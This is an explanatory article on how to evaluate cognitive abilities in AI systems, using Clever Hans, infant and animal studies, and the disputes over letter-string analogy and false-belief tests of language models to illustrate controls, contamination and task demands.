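# How to Evaluate the Cognitive Capabilities of Advanced AI Systems

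## What it means to measure a cognitive capability

A cognitive capability is a general ability, such as reasoning, memory or understanding other people's beliefs, that explains success across many different tasks. Cognitive evaluation of artificial intelligence is the attempt to find out which of these abilities produce an AI system's behavior. The field draws on machine learning, where researchers compare systems by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test items), and on psychology, where researchers have argued for over a century about how to interpret test scores. Most of the systems studied are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply.

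By late 2026, the strongest AI systems had settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations, and they often finished software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. These results show that AI can solve hard problems, but it is still unclear which abilities produce the solutions and how far those abilities carry over to other work.

### Scores and abilities

The entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the parts of a study with the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do maths. The ability to do maths is the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. The researcher picks a task that should draw on this ability, such as multiplying three-digit integers, writes a thousand problems, and chooses a metric that summarizes the answers as one number, such as the proportion correct. Only the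 construct can't be observed, so the researcher has to infer it from the score. If the model gets 94% of the products right, the inference that it can do maths can still be wrong, since a pocket calculator would score 100% without having a general ability to do maths.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the intended construct and nothing else. It depends on who takes the test. Among schoolchildren, multiplication may be a fair sign of wider mathematical ability, because children who multiply well tend to be good at other maths too, but that is a fact about children. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes the general point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference: IQ tests and medical licensing exams rest on assumptions about people that may not hold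 for a machine. (Psychometricians have a precise version of the requirement, measurement invariance, which matters once a test battery scores people and AI side by side.)

It matters which ability produced a success, mostly because different abilities predict different behaviour in new situations. Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, takes an example from the naturalist George Romanes, who in 1892 described a cat that opened a latched door. She hung from the handle by one paw, pressed the thumb-piece with the other and pushed off the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the latch, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she was copying people, she would need someone to copy. If she had found the movements by trial and error, she would probably fail with a new latch. Watching her open the same door again would not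 show which explanation is right.

Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) treats performance as the result of both underlying knowledge and task demands, meaning everything a test requires of the subject, relevant or not. A subject can therefore fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without it. The classic example of passing without the ability is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

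### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a horse named Hans, using methods much like those of an elementary school. By 1904 Hans was giving daily exhibitions in a courtyard, where he answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, meaning nine tenths. He also appeared to spell, tell the time and find the discordant note in a chord. Simple fraud was hard to believe because von Osten charged no fee and Hans answered other questioners when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the case in *Clever Hans* (1911).

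In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse. Mitchell's essay repeats the common account that an inquiry that year declared his abilities genuine, but the report the thirteen signed was narrower. They had looked for tricks, meaning intentional help from the questioner, and found none. They thought they could also exclude the familiar kinds of unintentional signal, and they recommended a proper scientific investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think. Hans still got nearly everything right when they hid von Osten behind another questioner, but that questioner was asking simple sums and knew the answers.

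Pfungst removed that knowledge. Working with Stumpf in October and November, he showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number on 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men knew the answer.

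Von Osten's supporters excused Hans's failures when the questioner didn't know the answer by saying that a sensitive animal notices the ignorance, loses respect and starts to play about. Fatigue was an unlikely cause, because Pfungst alternated these trials with ones where the questioner knew the answer, and a tired horse should have failed at both. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and asked questions to which Pfungst knew the answers. Hans was right on 2 of 35 trials when he couldn't see the questioner, and on 89% of 56 trials when the questioner stepped into view while Hans was still wearing the blinders. Neither the questioner's ignorance nor distress at the blinders explains these failures.

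The mistakes were informative too. In one series that Pfungst prints, Hans saw the cards 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3 while the questioner did not, and tapped 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9. Every answer is too high, as you would expect from an animal waiting for a signal to stop. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose, without asking anything, and could get any answer he liked from Hans. Stumpf published the explanation on 9 December 1904.

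The hidden card is a model example of a control condition, a version of a test built to rule out another explanation. In the courtyard shows, "Hans can add" and "Hans watches the questioner" predicted the same taps, so more correct sums could not have shown which explanation was right. Hans was not doing arithmetic, but he did have a remarkable ability to see movements that a circus manager had missed.

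### The hidden toy

The opposite error is to take a failure as proof that an ability is missing. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they have not yet developed object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. But to search, an infant must also remember the toy and coordinate several movements to uncover and grasp it. An infant who has object permanence but cannot do these things would still fail the test.

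Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that doesn't require infants to reach for anything. They showed five-month-olds a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they placed a box behind the screen. The infants looked reliably longer at an impossible event, in which the screen swung through the space where the box should have been, than at an event in which it stopped when it reached the hidden box. The researchers inferred that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen.

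That inference has its own Clever Hans problem, because looking time also depends on what is familiar and what is new, and the impossible event repeats the full swing the infants had already been watching. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which event infants saw first and concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times. Later work has not reconciled the measures. Infants begin to grasp for hidden objects at around 8 to 10 months, but some looking-time studies put object permanence as early as 3 months. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, which measured infants' pupil size, found evidence only in the older group. Piaget may yet turn out to be partly right about young infants, but their failure to search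 was not enough to show it.

*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a clearer example from research on dogs. An experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the treat, and early researchers concluded that they cannot track hidden objects. Later research showed that the container was distracting the dogs, which followed it instead of the food. Results from several other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

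### What kind of subject a language model is

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits), and in later stages so that its answers score higher with human raters or automatic checks. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even during a conversation, so nothing carries over from one test session to the next unless something outside the model stores it.

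A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the question and the exchange so far. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding program usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A model that scores 70% might always solve the same 70% of items, or it might solve each item 70% of the time, and only repeated runs would show which. Many current models also write intermediate text before the answer, called a reasoning trace. It reads like a person thinking aloud, but it may not accurately record how the model reached the answer.

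Most users interact with a model through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, and stored notes. A better harness can raise a score without any change in the model's weights, so strictly the score measures the model and harness together. When many systems work together, it is not obvious what to test. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) observes that evaluating single drones reveals little about what a swarm can do.

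A model processes each input through a series of calculations, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record all the activations, overwrite some of them, or switch off part of the model to see how its behaviour changes, which is known as ablation.

Some of this has a loose human parallel, since people think aloud, use notebooks and calculators, and give different answers on different days. But researchers can't give a person the same test a thousand times without the person remembering earlier sittings, run exact copies of that person under different conditions, or record and rewrite the activity of a whole brain. Frozen weights have no good human parallel either, because people keep learning while they take a test. These differences should make a model a far more convenient subject than an infant, but many models are closed, and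 companies change them. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, argued in April 2023 that without fixed versions and random seeds (the numbers that make a random draw repeatable), researchers have to treat chat models as "non-human subjects".

### How results mislead

Models are much worse subjects than infants in one respect, because their training data may contain the test items or close copies of them. This is called contamination. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a benchmark of common sense from 2012, had fewer than 300 handwritten items. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the reader must say what "it" is. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. The benchmark was meant to use items that did not appear in online text. As Ivanova (2023) recounts in *Running cognitive evaluations on large language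 models*, the whole set is now freely available online, so a model that answers correctly may have memorized the answer.

The same benchmark had a problem with shortcuts, which are unintended regularities that let a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Given a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a model can choose the racecar just by associating "racecar" with "fast". By 2020 models were scoring over 90%. Ivanova describes a control by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted either the first half of each sentence or the candidate nouns, so that models had nothing to reason from. Models still chose the right noun more often than chance. The benchmark no longer separates the best models of 2026, but the control works for any multiple-choice test.

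Irrelevant task demands can lower a model's score by hiding an ability it has. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of long sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Models receive digits in chunks, which may not line up with the place values that the sum depends on. Forcing the model to chunk numbers from right to left greatly improved its arithmetic, which means the format had caused much of the failure. The strongest systems of 2026 have little trouble with such sums and can also pass them to a calculator, but other formats may still hide abilities in the same way.

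Comparisons with people need further care, because people and models are often tested under different conditions. In 2022 researchers reported that the language model GPT-2 failed to pick the right verb in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds is/are". The human participants had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after each answer, while the model had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave another model, Chinchilla, some example sentences first, it outscored the humans. Current models no longer struggle with such grammar, but researchers still disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Some want identical conditions for both, while others want conditions that suit how each subject works. Ivanova advises matching the conditions or openly justifying the difference.

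Testers also have biases. Mitchell shows three smiling faces, a baby's, a monkey's and a robot's. The baby is probably happy, the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot is running a program. People read human feelings and abilities into all three without trying, and they can make the same mistake with a fluent chatbot. The opposite bias is to deny that a machine has an ability merely because it gets its results differently from people.

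### Borrowing from the study of infants and animals

Researchers who study infants and animals have lived with most of these problems for a long time, since they cannot simply ask their subjects what they understand. Several people have proposed that AI evaluation should take over their methods. Frank (2023) made the case in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* from developmental psychology, and Voudouris and colleagues made it from comparative cognition, the study of how animals think. Ivanova turned the lessons into ten practical rules. One is to check whether a model prefers the same answer when the question is left out; another is to trust success on many varied tests of an ability over success on one. Mitchell's version has six principles:

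1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in the subject.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other ways of producing the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether success survives changes that should not matter.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score. (Mitchell's group asked models to state the rule they had used on a set of visual puzzles, ConceptARC.)
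5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important, and the one that AI research most neglects. The example is a dispute that began in 2007, when researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, helped by one character and pushed down by another. Most of the infants then reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 a group under Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, most infants chose the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, the infants split evenly. The first author of the original study replied in 2015 that Scarf's scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found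 no significant preference for the helper.

That took seventeen years, and few AI models stay in use for even two. This speed is one reason to doubt that the methods will transfer fully. Mitchell reports hearing that negative results are not worth publishing because AI improves so fast. That is a poor reason to skip the controls, but a finding about one model may indeed not hold for its successor. The other difficulty has no precedent in animal research. Pfungst's hidden card would work as well on a horse today as it did in 1904, but a control for a language model may stop working after publication, because the paper that describes it goes online and may be in the next model's training data.

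## Letter-string analogies and altered test items

If test items may be in a model's training data, evaluators can alter them so that memorized answers no longer work. Much of the argument over this method concerns puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Most people answer pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The puzzle also allows pqrd, on the rule "replace the last letter with d", but researchers count pqrt as correct because most people prefer it and its rule is more abstract.

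The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in the 1980s and later worked with Mitchell on computer programs that solve them. They are meant to measure analogical reasoning, the ability to find a relation in one situation and apply it in another. Letters work well for this because the solver needs to know almost nothing except the order of the alphabet. But relying on alphabetical order is also a weakness when testing a language model, because its training text is full of alphabetical sequences.

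### GPT-3 against undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy problem. The letter-string problems used six kinds of change, such as removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string, and the harder ones added up to three complications, such as a string in reverse order. The digit matrices were three-by-three grids of digits with the last cell missing, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual test of abstract reasoning. The verbal analogies were multiple-choice questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" In the story analogies, the solver had to pick which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

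GPT-3's odds of solving a letter-string problem correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times those of 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds on the matrices were 1.88 times those of 40 undergraduates. It was at or near human level on four sets of verbal analogies. It did worse than 54 undergraduates on the stories, where its odds were 0.37 times theirs and 15 of them made no mistakes.

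GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of letter-string problems, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it to have. They had written the matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have memorized those answers.

### The same puzzle in a scrambled alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this success would hold when the items changed but the reasoning they required stayed the same. The approach comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, who called such items counterfactual because they change a condition people normally take for granted. One of their tasks was arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. Adapting to this requires understanding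 addition, not just memorizing sums. The models they tested mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, but worse than on the familiar ones.

Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and showed the new order with each puzzle. In other versions they replaced the letters with symbols. Here is a problem in a fully scrambled alphabet, which Damian Hodel and Jevin West had used in an earlier critique of the GPT-3 results:

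> Alphabet: xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
>
> If bfzt changes to bfzn, what does pdic change to?

In this alphabet b, f, z and t are consecutive, and n follows t, so the last letter has moved one place along. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s follows c, so the answer is pdis. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write pdid, and one who just replaced the last letter with n would write pdin.

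The table compares people, whom Lewis and Mitchell recruited online, with GPT-4, which was a leading model in 2023.

| Items | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets together | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with one twist, all alphabets together | 35.8% | 27.1% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
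| Digit matrices, missing cell moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

People did about equally well on the simple letter strings in every alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did worse in the altered alphabets, and worst with symbols. The contrast is smaller on harder letter strings, because people find these difficult even in the ordinary alphabet.

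The human baseline had also changed. GPT-3 scored about the same as it had for Webb and colleagues, but the online participants did better on the simple letter strings than the undergraduates had, so GPT-3 no longer outperformed the human group. Its earlier advantage therefore depended partly on which people were tested.

On the matrix problems, GPT-4 did about as well with symbols as with digits, so it was not relying on familiar runs of digits. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell away from the bottom right corner, its score fell by 33 points, even though it correctly located the missing cell in all nine checks. Perhaps GPT-4 was much better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in one. The story result is weaker evidence because there were only 18 stories.

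### Was the trouble with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet tests more than analogy because the solver must also convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Counting would then be a task demand that hides the models' ability to reason by analogy, just as having to reach for the toy hid what Piaget's infants understood.

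They tested this by giving GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. In the problem above, a program can turn bfzt and bfzn into 6 7 8 9 and 6 7 8 10. The string pdic becomes 21 22 23 24, so the answer is 21 22 23 25, which is pdis. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems without the tool, but with the tool it did about as well as people. When they gave it the tool but told it not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without code also helped, but it still did much worse than people.

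Webb and colleagues also addressed contamination. Hodel and West had posted their problems online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so Webb and colleagues made up a new alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well with it.

Lewis and Mitchell answer that solvers only need to see which letter comes next, not know that b is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 could do that. When they showed it an altered alphabet and asked for the letter after a given one, it was almost always right. For the letter before, it was right 97% of the time even when the letters had moved. This objection is good for puzzles with a step of one but weaker for steps of two, which Webb and colleagues also used, because GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Naming the next letter on request is also easier than working out that "next" is the relation that matters and then applying it,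 all without writing anything down.

The two sides also disagree about whether running code is a legitimate way to solve the puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell intended the puzzles to exclude arithmetic on letter positions. Webb and colleagues point out that people also often solve a strange problem by turning it into a familiar one, and that GPT-4 did this without being instructed to.

The errors are more informative than this argument, because they indicate that finding positions was not the only difficulty. According to the 2024 preprint of the reply, GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 problems wrong, so "human level" here meant about 58% correct. It failed all 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, although 16 of its answers fitted some other valid rule. It also got 14 of 20 sorting problems wrong.

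One set of GPT-4's failures supports the counting explanation. It got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it ran the code and got the right answer.

Webb and colleagues are right about much of the drop on scrambled alphabets, so that drop is poor evidence that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy. But difficulty with counting does not explain all the letter-string failures, and it is hard to see how it could explain the failures on matrices with a moved cell, which use the same digits and rules as the originals.

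### Eight-year-olds and secret codes

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave simpler letter-string puzzles to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four language models. Each got five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the equivalent puzzles in Greek letters, then in a row of keyboard symbols such as * @ %. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were secret code letters.

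| Solver | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no better than most of the models in the ordinary alphabet, but their scores didn't fall when the characters changed. To find out why the models did worse, Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule alone. All four models could still repeat a symbol, but they had trouble moving back one place or forward two, which, unlike repeating, requires knowing the order of the characters. That fits the counting explanation. However, the explanation doesn't fit Claude 3.5's drop in analogy score, because the model was about equally good at naming neighbouring characters in all three alphabets.

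The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by limiting them to ten tokens, which left no room to work anything out before answering, whereas a child can stop and think. In the preliminary comparison reported in the 2024 preprint, Claude 3.5's score also varied from 53% to 88% depending on how the question was phrased. The researchers used the phrasing that worked best overall.

The row of symbols printed in the paper does not match the answer key for three of the five symbol puzzles. This is probably a misprint, because adults could hardly have scored 89% with the wrong row, but anyone repeating the study should check which row the models received. The paper came out in April 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024.

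### Learning from errors

Wrong answers can suggest how a subject was trying to solve a problem, which a score alone does not show. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, sorted samples of wrong answers by hand. Among people's errors, 39% followed a different but defensible rule, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The GPT models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one they were given, as in the answer pdid above. Very few people did this. This error is more direct evidence of interference from training than any drop in the total score.

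Removing a task demand can also change the errors a model makes. In the final version of their reply, Webb and colleagues report that when GPT-4 used code, 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the human figure. Stevenson and colleagues still found a difference in their simpler puzzles, where 5% to 21% of the models' answers copied a change literally, as in pqrd, while people's answers never did.

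McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted language models' errors from how the models learn. A language model learns to predict probable text, so they expected it to do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One test used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so an improbable sentence should be no harder than a probable one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was an improbable one.

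McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write long reasoning traces. The model did much better overall, but it was still more accurate and needed shorter reasoning traces when the correct answer was probable.

Small models still showed a similar asymmetry in 2026. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two of them on three-letter strings. After two worked examples, both could mostly replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but they were worse at replacing the first letter with the previous one. In the backward puzzles, one of the models, a Gemma model, got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged final letter every time. The alphabet appears in text far more often forwards than backwards, so this is the kind of error McCoy and colleagues would predict, though the experiment was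 not designed to test their explanation.

### What makes an alteration fair

A fair alteration changes neither the ability that the item requires nor the difficulty of the rest of the task for each kind of subject. The scrambled alphabet arguably meets the first condition, and the dispute over counting is about the second. Even if people do as well on the altered items as on the originals, the alteration may have made the task harder for a model. Researchers therefore need to check that the model understands the altered format, as Lewis and Mitchell did, and to try removing any demand they suspect of adding difficulty, as Webb and colleagues did by letting the model use code. They also need to check the scoring, because if the alteration makes a second rule equally natural, some answers marked wrong will be good ones.

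When a model's score drops on fair altered items, its original success must have depended partly on something the alteration removed. The model may have memorized answers, or it may have a real ability that works best on familiar material. People also reason better about familiar things, so a drop does not show that the ability is missing. The score on the altered items matters too. GPT-4 still solved 47.7% of the matrices with a moved cell, where a guess would almost never be right.

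An unchanged score on altered items rules out only the explanation the alteration was designed to test. If Lewis and Mitchell had stopped after replacing digits with symbols, GPT-4 would have looked as robust as the human participants. A different alteration revealed the weakness, and researchers can't know in advance how many alterations are enough. The same problem arises when they make small changes to stories about false beliefs.

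### Scrambled alphabets in 2026

The strongest recent models have little trouble with these puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested current models on scrambled-alphabet items. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 99.17% and 97.33% in the two conditions, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fell from 58.67% to 29.50%. The human baseline for items with a step of two was 51.5%. The test still separates some models from others, but people no longer outperform the best models on scrambled alphabets.

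Stevenson and colleagues used their results with the 2024 models to support the view that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human. GPT-5.4's scores are strong evidence against that view for this kind of puzzle. They are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.4 solves it, and the model gave few wrong answers to analyze for clues.

Contamination is a possible explanation, because puzzles of this type have been online since 2023 and Long and colleagues used a single fixed alphabet. Testers can easily generate a new alphabet for every item, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 400 trillion trillion ways. Publishing this method would not give away the answers. A model could still have practised on other scrambled alphabets. In that case, a high score on a new alphabet would show that it had learned to handle scrambling, and testers would need to change something else to find out how far the ability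 extends.

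## False-belief tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use this to predict what they will do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper about chimpanzees. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models are based on stories for young children. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

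### Why Sally has to be wrong

The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. If Anne had left it there, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without thinking about Sally. Three-year-olds often choose the box, but children get better at the task over the next few years.

Testers also ask where the marble really is. A child who gets this wrong has lost track of the story, so a wrong answer about Sally would not be evidence of trouble understanding beliefs. In other controls, Sally's belief is true. In one, Anne moves a different object and leaves the marble in the basket, so a child will fail by assuming that anyone who leaves the room is mistaken. In another, Sally watches Anne move the marble, so a child will fail by always naming the first hiding place.

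A child could still pass all these versions by following a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. Researchers who study apes have argued about this rule for years. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly expected to find something. The apes may have understood the actor's belief, or they may have learned the rule. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want researchers to ask the same question about language models. Morgan's canon, a maxim in animal research, is to prefer the simpler psychological explanation when it is sufficient. Pang and colleagues doubt that the maxim is justified in general, but they think tests of models should at least try to rule out learned associations.

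### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the study, so the models could not have memorized them. Half the tasks followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and the other half were about misleading containers, such as a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another in which she tells a friend what she has found.

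Each task had three control stories in which Sam's belief is true, because she looks inside, because the label is correct, or because a cousin tells her about the popcorn. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. A model passed a task only if it got all 16 answers right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the success rate of six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo passed 20%, and the smaller and older models passed none. The comparison with children is loose and, if anything, understates the models' performance, since studies of children seldom score so strictly.

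Kosinski posted a first version of the paper in February 2023 and added the true-belief controls only after critics and reviewers had responded. The first version proposed that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. Ullman (2023) replied within the month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made eight small changes to two of the stories and tested them on GPT-3-davinci-003, the best performer in the first version. The table gives six of the changes. In the last two rows, John puts a cat in one container and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

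| Change to the story | Correct belief | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is inside | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | Chest | 94% |
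| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket | 99% |

The answers also depended on wording. When the sentence about the transparent bag ended "She loves eating", the model favoured popcorn, at 58%. Ullman had first reported that the model favoured chocolate here too, but traced that mistake to an extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be odd to credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned how to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few examples from two tasks cannot show how often a model fails. That is a fair statistical point, but his revised study supports Ullman about GPT-3-davinci-003, which had passed 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% when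 Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

Kosinski also objected that a model may fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed that story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This resembles the dispute over counting in letter-string puzzles, but the excuse is weaker here, because working out what Sam can see is arguably part of working out what she believes, whereas counting has little to do with analogy.

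### People fail some of the alterations too

Ullman had assumed that people would find the changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested 757 people on such changes, and they failed on half of them. The GPT models also did poorly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models did significantly worse than the people.

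This was one part of a study with 1,907 participants. In the main part, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with 15 separate sessions per model for each test, and compared the results with those of about 50 people per test. On the standard false-belief stories, people and all three models got nearly everything right, so by 2023 performance on these stories no longer distinguished the models. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' behaviour in a set of "strange stories".

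The fifth test was about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 did worse than people on such questions and GPT-3.5 got almost all of them wrong, while Llama 2 scored 100% in all but one session.

Both results were misleading. The GPT models nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It had been reluctant to commit to an answer, which was arguably reasonable. Llama 2's result was misleading because "No" was the correct answer in every story, so a model that always attributed ignorance would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote versions in which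 the speaker's words suggested that she knew, as well as neutral versions. People and GPT-4 distinguished between the versions, but Llama 2 did not.

### Same answers or same computation

By 2025 the evidence was mixed, and new models and tests kept appearing. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the disagreement came from two ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. A person sees someone act and infers a mental state, *M*, by a mental procedure, *f*. A model reads about the same action and gives an answer, *M′*, by its own procedure, *f′*. You can ask whether *M* and *M′* match, which is a question about behaviour, or whether *f* and *f′* match, which is a question about computation.

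An AI system can give the same answers as a child without reaching them the same way. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot taking the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could program the robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would then pass without recognizing itself, but this wouldn't make the test a bad one for children.

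Most researchers who credit models with theory of mind point to answers that match people's. Kosinski, for example, appeals to Alan Turing's view that there is no practical difference between having such an ability and behaving as if one had it. Most sceptics use altered test items to argue that models compute their answers differently from people. Ullman wrote in 2023 that a model might lack theory of mind even if it passed every variation, while the tests remained valid for children, because we have other reasons to think that children and models work differently. Two people could therefore accept every score in this section and still disagree about whether models have theory of mind.

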